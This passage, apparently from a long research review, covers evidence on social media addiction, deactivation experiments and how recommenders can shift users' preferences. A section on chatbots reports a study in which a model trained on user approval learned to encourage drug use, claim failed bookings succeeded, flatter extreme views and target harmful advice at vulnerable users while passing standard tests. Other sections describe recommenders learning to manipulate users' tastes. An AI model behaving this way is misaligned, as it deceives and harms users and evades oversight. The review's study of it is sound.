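Most of the evidence is about likes. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) analysed over a million posts and found that people posted more frequently when they received likes at a higher rate, much as reward-learning models predict. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models of how 2,696 Twitter users spaced their posts. The best models combined learning from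 likes with habit, meaning that people kept to their recent pace whatever response they got. Frequent posters and older users relied more on habit, while younger users adjusted more to likes.

Both studies describe posting, but people spend most of their time on a feed looking at other people's posts. The studies also show that people respond to rewards, which is true of most human behaviour. They don't test whether unpredictable rewards hold people longer than regular ones. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* points out that there is no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms use a variable-ratio schedule. A reverse-chronological feed would also mix good posts with dull ones, so unpredictability doesn't depend on ranking, although ranking could change how often good posts appear.

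### From heavy use to a clinical disorder

The economists' definition of addiction, habit combined with poor self-control, includes people who aren't ill, whereas a clinical diagnosis requires serious harm. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5, lists gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, and a diagnosis requires at least four of nine signs within a year, such as repeated failed attempts to stop. The World Health Organization also recognises gaming disorder, which it defines by impaired control, giving gaming priority over other activities, and continuing despite harm, with significant damage to the person's life. Neither organisation lists social media addiction as a disorder.

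Researchers who study compulsive use adapt criteria from other addictions, and their estimates depend heavily on where they set the threshold. *Self-Control in Cyberspace* (2019) cites a survey in which 64% of smartphone users felt they used their phones too much, which measures regret rather than compulsive use. In *Digital Addiction*, 84% of participants often or always had at least one of the milder signs, such as using the phone for longer than intended, and 41% had at least one sign of more severe addiction, such as losing sleep. One sign is a very low threshold, and the questions were about phones in general.

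Stricter definitions give much lower figures. The World Health Organization's European office reported in 2024 that 11% of adolescents across 44 countries and regions showed problematic social media use in 2022, up from 7% in 2018. Its survey counted those who reported at least six of nine symptoms. A 2019 study by Facebook researchers estimated that 3.1% of American users had both trouble controlling their use and serious problems with sleep, work or relationships that they attributed to Facebook. Even 3% of a service with billions of users would be a great many people. All these figures come from questionnaires, which can identify people at risk but can't replace a clinician's assessment.

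### Research inside the companies

Leaks and lawsuits have made some unpublished research public. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook surveys in which about one in eight users described compulsive use that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. That is about four times the published figure of 3.1%, and the difference probably comes largely from how severe a problem had to be to count.

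Court filings in the American litigation over young people's use of social media describe a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury. Reuters reported in November 2025 that, according to the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. The plaintiffs say that Meta buried evidence of harm. Meta says it stopped the project because the method was flawed. Participants who had read about the harms of social media could have expected to feel better without it, which may have affected their answers. The same objection applies to the published experiments, which also found improvements in wellbeing.

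In 2024, NPR reported on TikTok documents that Kentucky had improperly redacted in its lawsuit against the company. TikTok had worked out that people form a habit after watching 260 videos, which can take little more than half an hour. Kentucky's lawyers said such a user was likely to become addicted, but forming a habit doesn't by itself show that. The documents also showed that a time-limit tool reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. In *Digital Addiction*, limits cut use by 22 minutes, but users had chosen those limits, which closed the app. TikTok said the complaint quoted its documents misleadingly and out of context.

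### The dispute over the word

Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, thinks "addiction" may describe a small number of people who cannot stop using social media even though it seriously impairs their lives, but not the vast majority of users. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes this view at length to argue against the jury verdicts of March 2026. According to Nesi, some researchers believe that loss of control, withdrawal-like symptoms and continued use despite harm justify a diagnosis. Others respond that the evidence of neurological dependency is weak, that studies rely on self-reports, and that many heavy users aren't impaired unless they already had other problems.

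Another objection is that calling social media use an addiction can itself do harm. In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), Anderson and Wood found that 18% of a sample of Instagram users believed they were at least somewhat addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. In an experiment, people led to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it. Anderson and Wood think most people who believe they are addicted instead have strong habits, which they could change by altering the cues that trigger them.

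Defenders of the word "addiction" can reply that gambling disorder involves no substance either, and that psychiatrists accepted it because of the pattern of behaviour and the harm it does. They can also argue that people with severe problems find it harder to get treatment without a recognised diagnosis. These arguments support a diagnosis for severe cases, which Nesi doesn't rule out, but they don't justify applying the word to the average user.

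Much of the argument about platforms does not depend on whether users are addicted, because a company can profit from use that people regret even if they are not ill. Nesi argues that keeping the addiction label narrow strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable, since calling ordinary use an addiction shifts attention from the product's design to the individual. Techdirt, however, treats Nesi's caution about the label as a point in the companies' favour.

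### Logging off

Heavy social media users tend to report worse wellbeing, but unhappy people may also turn to their phones more. To test whether social media use lowers wellbeing, researchers have paid randomly chosen people to stop using it. In an experiment before the 2018 American midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook for four weeks. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Stroud and Tucker, 2025) reports two much larger experiments before the 2020 election. One group deactivated Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and a comparison group for only the first, so the results show the effect of the five extra weeks.

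The table compares these with the two treatments in *Digital Addiction*. The indices differ somewhat between experiments.

| What people gave up | For how long | Improvement in wellbeing (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 4 weeks | 0.09 |
| Facebook, 2020 | 5 additional weeks | 0.060 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 5 additional weeks | 0.041 |
| 39% of use of six apps (bonus) | 3 weeks | 0.09 |
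| 16% of use of six apps (limits) | up to 6 weeks | 0.04, not significant |

All the effects are small. An improvement of 0.06 would move a typical person from the middle of the distribution to about the 52nd percentile. In their brief, Allcott and colleagues make a more favourable comparison, noting that 0.09 is 25% to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help and individual therapy. In the bonus group, though, the gain came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. The changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not significant.

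Some of the results are also fragile. The Instagram effect is no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjust for having tested several outcomes (Reason, 2025). The bonus effect also weakens after such an adjustment. The 2020 deactivation study suggests that Facebook's effect comes from people over 35 and Instagram's from women under 25, but those analyses were exploratory. Participants also knew they had deactivated their accounts, so their expectations may account for part of every figure in the table.

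A small average could still reflect a large effect on a few people. If leaving Facebook improved the emotional state of 6% of users by one standard deviation and did nothing for everyone else, the average improvement would also be 0.06 standard deviations. Such unevenness is plausible because the estimates of self-control problems range from almost nothing to well over an hour and a half a day. In *Digital Addiction*, an index that combined addiction and wellbeing measures improved two to three times as much among people who had scored high for addiction or wanted to cut down.

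Broader interventions seem to help more. U.S. Right to Know's *Blocking mobile phone internet for two weeks may boost mood* describes a randomised trial in which 467 adults blocked internet access on their phones but could still call and text. They reported clear improvements in mood and mental health, slept about 18 minutes more a night, and spent more time exercising and seeing people. The block also removed web browsing, news and games, so the trial provides little evidence about social media in particular.

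### A service that its users would rather not exist

Deactivation experiments remove one person from a platform while everyone else stays. This matters because people may keep using a service partly to avoid being the only one without it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) used offers of real money to measure how much being the only one without a service matters to American college students.

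Researchers first asked university students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept using it. In the 2023 version of their paper, the average answers were $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, which by the usual economic standard means the apps make students better off. The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of everyone at the university, including the student's own. On average, students would have paid $28 for this to happen with TikTok and $10 with Instagram.

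The two answers are consistent if being left out makes students worse off. A student values TikTok at $59 compared with being off it alone, but would be $28 better off if nobody had it. Being the only one without TikTok is therefore $87 worse than nobody having it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, because users have good reason to stay on a platform that many of them would prefer did not exist.

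This weakens the argument from revealed preference even for people with perfect self-control. A student in the trap who opens TikTok every day is making a sensible choice, and regrets only that everyone else uses it too. Self-set time limits wouldn't help much, since they change only one person's use. The students' answers may partly reflect what they thought they ought to want. Students also live in unusually close contact with other users, so the figures may not apply to older adults.

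### Adolescents

Nearly all the experiments above recruited adults, while most of the public debate is about teenagers. *Digital Addiction* found similar effects for participants under 30, but included nobody under 18. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest that adolescents may form habits more easily and be less aware of their self-control problems, which would make the adult figures too low for them. They add that teenagers may get more out of social media, since many rely on it for their friendships.

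Researchers studying the effects on wellbeing have argued mainly over survey data. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied in 2022 that this figure combined social media with television and computers, and girls with boys. When they looked only at girls' use of social media, the association was several times stronger. In 2023 the US National Academies reviewed the research and concluded that the evidence didn't support the claim that social media changes adolescent health across the population, but accepted that it can harm some adolescents and benefit others.

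How people use social media may matter more than how long they use it. In 2025, Xiao and colleagues reported in the medical journal JAMA on about 4,300 American children followed from around the age of ten. Those who became increasingly unable to control their social media use were about twice as likely to show suicidal behaviour as those whose addictive use stayed low, while total screen time at the start of the study was not clearly linked to that risk. This fits Nesi's view that the serious harm falls on a minority. But the study was observational, so distress may also make some children lose control of their social media use.

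Teenagers may also see different content. In *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026), the online-safety advocate Larry Magid contrasts a feed full of aviation with the misogyny, homophobia and racism that high-school students describe in theirs. Averages over screen time would miss such differences. Magid has advised Meta for years and is reporting conversations, so his account is a reason to study what individual feeds contain, but it can't show how common such feeds are.

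### Ranking or social media as such

Ranking increases use. In a 2020 experiment by Guess and colleagues, people whose feeds switched to reverse-chronological order spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram. People want to spend some of that extra time. Magid, for example, tried Facebook's chronological feed, found it boring and went back to the ranked one.

It is harder to say how much of the unwanted time comes from ranking. The 31% in *Digital Addiction* covers everything that tempts people about six apps. One of the six, the web browser, took up 44 of the 153 minutes and doesn't rank anything by itself. The experiment also took place before short-video feeds spread to most platforms, so ranking may account for more of the problem now.

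Some of the harm to wellbeing must come from something other than ranking. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook early with those that got it later, between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, apparently because they compared themselves unfavourably with others. Facebook had not yet introduced News Feed, so engagement-based ranking can't have caused this. The harm of being left out, which creates the collective trap, also comes from who else is on a platform, and would remain if every feed were chronological.

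The deactivation experiments can't show how much each feature contributes, because deactivating an account removes friends' news, notifications, autoplay and the ranked feed all at once. Ranking could also do more harm than the small average effects in these experiments suggest, since contact with friends may be good for people and offset part of that harm. Isolating the effect of ranking would require an experiment that changes only the ranking, keeps people on the platform for months, and measures their wellbeing and self-control as well as the time they spend there. Platforms could easily run one, as they already randomly assign millions of users to different rankings.

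## How a recommender can change what its users prefer

Using a service can make people want to use it more, and a recommender may also change which items they want. The second effect is called a preference shift, and it is different from the system learning what the user already wanted. It is a further problem for clicks as a proxy, because the click-through rate can rise either when the system finds items the user already prefers or when it shifts the user's preferences toward the items it recommends.

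### Learning, discovering and changing a taste

Suppose someone clicks on 20% of the political clips in their feed in January and on 60% in June. The system may have learned which clips this person already liked. The person may have tried unfamiliar clips and discovered they enjoyed them. Or the clips may have changed what the person wants.

*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who has fixed tastes but has to discover them by estimating the value of each good from past experience. If two goods always come together, the consumer can't tell which one they enjoyed. A provider that knows nothing about the consumer's tastes can slow this learning most by offering more of the combinations that already dominate, and speed it up by splitting them up. A feed can therefore leave people mistaken about their own tastes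 without changing those tastes.

Click records alone can't separate these cases, as Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives an example in which two students click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The system has identical records for both, but only Alice is likely to click on an article about national politics.

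### Documentaries and outrage

A recommender can change its users' preferences in two ways. One is drift, in which a system that optimises for immediate clicks keeps showing people what they clicked on, and the exposure strengthens their taste for it. The other is learned influence, in which a system trained to maximise long-run engagement learns by trial and error to change users' preferences in ways that increase engagement.

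Suppose a user clicks on documentaries 30% of the time. The same user clicks on outrage clips only 20% of the time at first, but each clip shown raises that rate by one percentage point, up to 60%. The table gives the expected number of clicks if the system shows only one kind of item.

| Items shown | Documentaries | Outrage clips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.45 |
| 21 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
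| 100 | 30.0 | 51.8 |

A system that maximises clicks over ten items shows documentaries. One that maximises clicks over more than 21 items shows outrage clips, although each of the first ten gets fewer clicks than a documentary would. Engineers often set how much weight a system gives to future clicks with a discount factor, which makes each later click count for a fixed fraction of the one before. In this example, the system shows outrage clips once the factor is above about 0.91. Kasirzadeh and Evans used 0.999 in their simulations.

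*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result for a user who can change once and can't change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will always do best by causing the change.

Optimising over a longer horizon can also protect users, which counts against keeping systems short-sighted. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading item gets a click now but lowers the user's trust in later recommendations. A system optimised only for the next click always chooses clickbait, while one optimised over a longer horizon avoids it because the lost trust leads to fewer clicks later. According to the paper, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

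### Drift

A short-sighted system can still end up showing outrage. Recommenders often show some items at random to learn how people respond. If one item in ten is a randomly chosen outrage clip, the user will have seen 11 of them after about 110 items, and the user's click rate on outrage will be 31%. Outrage clips are then more likely than documentaries to get the next click. If the system updates its estimates quickly enough to track this change, it switches to outrage, and the click rate rises to 60% without the system planning ahead.

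Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model drift in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*. They place a person's opinion *x* on a scale from −1 to 1. Leaving aside the influence of friends, clicking on an item at position *u* changes the opinion to

$$x_{k+1} = \alpha x_0 + \beta x_k + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\,u$$

Here *x*₀ is the person's original opinion, and α and β are the weights on the original and current opinions. If α = 0.5, β = 0.2, the original opinion is 0 and every item is at 1, then the first click moves the person to 0.3, and further clicks move them towards 0.375. If they stop clicking, they return to 0.

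People can limit this drift by clicking less whenever their opinion has moved too far. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if the recommendations and friends' opinions are far enough from the person's own, the probability of clicking falls towards zero and the direct effect of the recommendations disappears. But people have to notice the drift first, and the model assumes that their original opinion always pulls them back. Friends who keep clicking can also pass the recommendations' influence on to them.

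Simulations based on real records show that it is hard to attribute a narrowing of consumption to recommendations. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of a feedback loop with eight recommenders, using the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users. They retrained each recommender every month on what the simulated users had chosen. Over time, each user's consumption became less evenly spread across items with all eight recommenders.

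The same decline occurred when users ignored all recommendations, so the recommender can't be the whole cause. When simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of their options were things they had already consumed often and another 40% were popular items, a mix that probably narrows consumption by itself. By the end, music listeners who relied more on recommendations spread their consumption more evenly than those who relied on them less.

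The recommender had a clearer effect on the whole market. The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated sales are, from 0 when all items sell equally to nearly 1 when a single item takes all the sales. For one algorithm on the Amazon data, it rose from 0.71 with no reliance on recommendations to 0.95 with full reliance. All of these results concern what people consume, and the simulation does not separately measure whether they come to want different things.

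### Making users more predictable

The best-known argument that recommenders learn to influence their users comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he says that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks will change users' preferences "so that they become more predictable". He also says that people with more extreme political views click more predictably, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

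A recommender can get more clicks from a user whose preferences are easier to predict. Suppose someone wants politics on half their visits and sport on the other half, and clicks 60% of the time when the system shows the topic they want but never otherwise. If the system can't tell which topic they want on a given visit, it gets a click 30% of the time. If the person comes to want politics on nine visits out of ten, showing only politics gets a click 54% of the time.

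But a system that maximises clicks would make users more predictable only where that brings more clicks. Someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable but brings in no clicks. In the documentary example, the change even makes the user harder to predict. Guessing "no click" for every documentary is right 70% of the time, while guessing "click" for every outrage clip is right only 60% of the time after the change.

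*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems whose goal is accurate prediction. A recommender with this goal can improve by making better predictions, by changing its users so that they are easier to predict, or by driving away the unpredictable ones. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change that an algorithm causes in its own incoming data. An incentive to cause such a change is "hidden" if the training method would not lead the system to act on it, even with unlimited training, and "revealed" if it would.

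The main finding is that changing the training method can reveal an incentive even if the goal stays the same. In one test, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. Engineers train it only on the current round's points, so it should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did.

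The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs that had been cooperating tended to score higher at each comparison, so the training kept and copied them. With large populations, cooperation became common. Another standard method, Q-learning, sometimes failed even without such selection. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards.

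They also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article always increased the user's interest in its topic. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. Moving the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

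A/B testing may have a similar effect. If users stay in the same group throughout a test, a ranking formula that changes their preferences in the first week gets credit for their extra clicks in the second. The company then keeps that formula, even if the model inside it predicts only immediate reactions. A two-week test can favour only changes that increase clicks within those two weeks, but a company runs many such tests, one after another.

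### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for influence on users that a system learns to exert because it increases long-run engagement. Tampering is possible if the system can increase its reward by changing a user's tastes and so their later clicks. To tell whether a system does this, we would compare its recommendations with those that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on tastes. A feed full of extreme content isn't enough evidence, since such content may get the most clicks even from people whose tastes haven't changed.

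Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this with a system that recommends 30 items to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing items and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Showing a partisan user an item from the opposing side makes them, on average, more likely to click on their own side's items later, up to a limit of 75%. They based this rule on research that found exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

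With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist items. It then mostly showed them right-wing items, which they rarely clicked on, and spent the second half on left-wing items, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists what they already liked, because it had no way to change their preferences in the simulation. It used the same strategy with users it had not been trained on.

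For comparison, a simpler system recommended its first ten items at random and then kept to the source with the highest click rate. It earned similar rewards, yet the learning system turned to tampering in every training run. The simpler system also polarises partisan users a little by accident, because about three of its ten random items come from the opposing side.

One possible remedy is to reward the system according to a fixed model of the user's original tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that someone who became interested in politics on their own would still rarely see political content. A better remedy would have to distinguish changes that the system causes from those that would have happened anyway.

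### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), including Russell, propose a way to do this before a company releases a new recommender. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model of users on past records of what the system offered and what people chose. The model estimates each person's current preferences, then uses them to predict the next choice. Nobody observes preferences directly, so the researchers have to assume how preferences lead to choices.
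2. Simulate the new recommender. The model predicts a user's choice from the first set of items, adds it to the user's history, updates the estimated preferences, and repeats.
3. Simulate a baseline in the same way. The researchers define "natural" preference shifts as those that would occur if the system offered items at random.
4. Train the recommender on an objective that counts the user's original and natural preferences as well as their current ones.

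With equal weights, as in the experiments, that objective is

$$\sum_t \left[\, r(x_t, u_t) + r(x_t, u_0) + r(x_t, u_t^{\text{natural}}) \,\right]$$

Here *r* is how much someone with given preferences would value the chosen item *x*, *u*ₜ is the user's current preferences, and *u*₀ is the user's original preferences. An item that appeals only to preferences the system has created scores well on the first term and badly on the other two.

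The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose preferences drift towards whatever the system seems likely to offer. Users with certain preferences also chose less randomly, which gave a recommender an incentive to shift users towards those preferences. The table compares a short-sighted system with two that used reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error to maximise reward over time. Higher numbers mean users valued the items more.

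| Items judged by | Short-sighted | Long-run engagement | Long-run, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The system trained for long-run engagement produced the most engagement, but users with their original preferences would have given its items a value slightly below zero. The penalty largely prevented this. It also reduced engagement by 30% compared with the unpenalised long-run system, a large loss for a company that sells advertisements, but by only 8% compared with the short-sighted system. The higher scores in the last two rows are unsurprising, since the penalised system was trained to raise them.

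Those results came from training on the simulated users, whose preferences the researchers could read directly. A real company would have only the model from step 1. When the researchers trained the penalised system on that model instead, it did almost as well. But the model overestimated how well the unpenalised long-run system served users' original preferences, scoring it 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. The model still ranked the penalised system higher, but a company that used it to decide whether a recommender was safe enough to release could underestimate the harm.

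### Chatbots trained on user approval

Chatbots can learn from their users' approval much as recommenders learn from clicks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a chatbot to get thumbs-up ratings from users played by other language models. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already had safety training.

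Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When users talked about wanting to take drugs or steal, the chatbot learned to encourage them. When its booking tool failed, it learned to say the booking had succeeded, because the user couldn't see the error. It also learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme.

In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of users respond well to harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise them and give harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earned the most approval because the harmful replies pleased the 2% without reducing approval from the other 98%. Recommenders also adapt to each user, so an average over all users could hide similar behaviour in a feed.

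The remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking rather than lie to them. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change after training, and showed none when only 2% of users were susceptible.

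Most of this exploits weaknesses that users already had rather than changing their preferences. In one task that came closer to preference change, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them much more likely to go ahead. However, the simulation was set up so that users who went ahead had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards, which Williams and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. They argue that their main results need only a small minority of real users to reward bad advice. That is plausible, but the experiments don't measure how many people would.

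### Do the simulations assume their result?

In all the simulations of preference shift, the researchers wrote the rule for how recommendations change users. Krueger and colleagues say that the shift in their news simulation exists "by construction", and Carroll and colleagues say in their 2022 paper that they chose a setup in which the system would act on its incentives. The documentary example also assumes a gain of one point per clip. These simulations and examples can't show that real feeds change people's tastes, because that requires measurements on real users.

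The simulations do show what standard training methods produce when users' tastes can change and changing them increases the system's reward. The system in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation learned to show people their opponents' views first, and the short-sighted program learned to cooperate with its future self, though nobody designed either to do so.

Even a weak influence on users' preferences can increase total clicks. If each outrage clip raised the click rate for outrage by only a tenth of a point, outrage would overtake documentaries in total clicks after 201 items instead of 21, and a heavy user of short videos can watch 201 in under an hour. But if the click rate for outrage levelled off below 30%, outrage would never overtake documentaries, however far ahead the system optimised.

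A recommender also has to learn that influencing users gets it more clicks. In a 2021 forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff accepts Russell's argument in principle but doubts that it described the algorithms of the time. The post argues that the gain from making people more predictable would probably be small compared with random noise and with the clicks available from serving their present tastes. The chatbot experiments give this some support, because when Williams and colleagues trained over conversations of up to ten steps instead of one or two, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. A recommender would find it even harder to link a click to a recommendation made 200 items earlier.

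Learned influence of this kind also requires a system that accounts for the later effects of its recommendations. The ranking formula that X published adds up predicted reactions to each post separately, so drift and selection through A/B tests are more likely causes of preference change on X. The risk of learned influence may be higher at other companies, since the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues cites work by YouTube and Meta on reinforcement learning for recommendations.

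### Is there a neutral baseline?

Penalising unnatural shifts requires a definition of a natural one. Ashton and Franklin think the idea is promising but criticise using random recommendations as the baseline. In the documentary example, if half of the items on the service are outrage clips, a random feed of 100 items contains about 50 of them, enough to take the user to the 60% limit. The user's taste for outrage then counts as natural, so a system that shows only outrage gets little or no penalty for the user's final preferences. The baseline also depends on what has been uploaded by creators, who may have been chasing clicks.

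Using the original preferences as the baseline avoids this problem, but it treats every new interest as damage. The preferences people would have without the recommender aren't a neutral baseline either, because people would then get their information from friends, newspapers or other apps, which also influence them.

When a user's preferences change, one difficulty is deciding whether their earlier or later judgement should count. If we treat click rates as a measure of liking, how much the user likes a set of 100 items depends on whether we measure the rates before or after the change.

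| Who judges the items | Documentaries | Outrage clips |
|---|---|---|
| The user at the start | 30 | 20 |
| The user at each moment | 30 | 51.8 |
| The user at the end | 30 | 60 |

Recommenders trained for long-run engagement score each moment by the user's judgement at that moment. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues compares eight possible objectives, including all three in the table, and finds problems with every one. Even following the person's original wishes can go wrong. In one example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

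The most cautious of the eight allows a change only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no system. This rules out the switch to outrage, but in many cases the only policy that passes is to do nothing. The paper also argues that the mathematics may not determine which changes are good. If the clips were chess lessons instead of outrage, the click rates could be the same, but many users would be glad of the change.

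### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin propose asking people which changes to their preferences they want. Such a wish is a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a certain film but wish they didn't (a guilty pleasure), or dislike mushrooms but wish they liked them. A system that knew about the mushroom wish could recommend mushroom recipes, whereas one that protected existing tastes would never help with it.

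People also care how their tastes change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible change from manipulation partly by whether the person would accept the process. Someone might be happy to become interested in politics by reading about it, but object to a feed that provoked them until they were hooked.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn users about an item's likely effect before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. Someone who had watched a few 1970s musicals could then say whether this was a real interest or a one-off, before the system filled their feed with more.

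Meta-preferences tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system could try to change them too. People's answers about their meta-preferences also have the same weaknesses as other stated preferences. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak wish to be different shouldn't automatically override a strong existing preference.

The timing of consent is another problem. In the documentary example, each outrage clip raises the user's click rate for outrage by a single point, and few people would refuse a clip over such a small change. To consent meaningfully, the user would need to know at the start that 40 clips would triple that rate. The user model in the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues is meant to forecast such changes, so a company could use it to ask people about a change in advance instead of comparing the change with a random feed.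 The answers would be only as good as the forecast, and in the simulations the model made the most manipulative system look better than it was.

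## Evidence on preference change in real users

A feed that narrows to a few subjects is weak evidence that its user's tastes have changed, because click records alone can't show whether they changed or the system learned what the user already liked. Creators may also be posting more of that material. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a study by Ribeiro and colleagues of nearly six million people who commented on YouTube videos. People who commented on less extreme right-wing channels were more likely to comment on far-right ones later. Recommendations could have caused this, or their interest could have been growing anyway.

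A direct test would randomly assign people to one of two feeds for a while, then offer everyone the same selection of items. If the two groups chose differently, the feeds must have changed the people. Hardly any studies do this, and most use one of the designs in the table.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | What the system serves in response to a fixed pattern of behaviour | How people react to it |
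| Browsing records combined with surveys | What people watch and how they reach it | Whether watching it changed them |
| Experiments that alter people's feeds | The effect of the alteration on views and behaviour | Effects that take longer than the experiment |

### Test accounts on TikTok

A test account is a program that uses a service according to fixed rules. It has no preferences that could change, so any drift in its feed must come from the system or the supply of content.

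Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 such accounts through American servers. Each account simulated an interest in flat-earth theories, vaccination, climate change or US politics, and nearly all favoured one side. Each first searched for and watched 25 videos on its topic, then spent about an hour a day on the For You feed, in most cases for 15 days. A language model used each video's description and transcript to decide whether it matched the account's interest. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped most others after a second or two.

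The table covers 32 accounts, eight per topic, that began with only their polarising topic. They also watched any cooking videos TikTok happened to show them.

| Topic | Videos on the topic, all eight accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | 43 |
| Flat earth | 735 | 6 |
| Vaccination | 126 | 1 |
| Climate change | 6 | 0.05 |

Political videos became common after the first day and outnumbered cooking videos throughout. On the other three topics, cooking videos overtook the polarising ones, after about five days for flat earth. Another 32 accounts began with equal numbers of cooking and polarising videos, and cooking almost completely dominated their feeds. Watching 25 more videos on the polarising topic after the third day made little difference.

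Pecher and colleagues think TikTok may hold back topics that attract misinformation. They note that vaccination hashtags are about as popular as political ones, so popularity alone can't explain the gap. But cooking was the only other subject these accounts would watch, and TikTok has many cooking videos, so some of the apparent suppression may just be the system moving towards whatever got the most likes.

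Accounts that took one side in US politics mostly saw videos from that side, and the balance did not drift over time. Four further accounts, run in January 2026, liked videos from both sides equally, but the left-leaning share of the political videos they saw rose from roughly 85% to 90%. Some audits from the 2024 election found a tilt to the right, so the direction probably depends on the news and on what is popular at the time.

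Studies using test accounts on YouTube have found little drift towards extremes. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon and colleagues, 2023) scored videos from −1 (very left-wing) to 1 (very right-wing). As the accounts followed one recommendation after another, the average score moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for the most right-wing accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing. A later study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues had programs copy the viewing histories of real people and then switch to moderate videos. YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting the extreme part of the history.

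These audits show that a one-sided feed is weak evidence about its user, because TikTok filled feeds with politics within days even when the users were programs that could not become more political.

### The rabbit-hole claim

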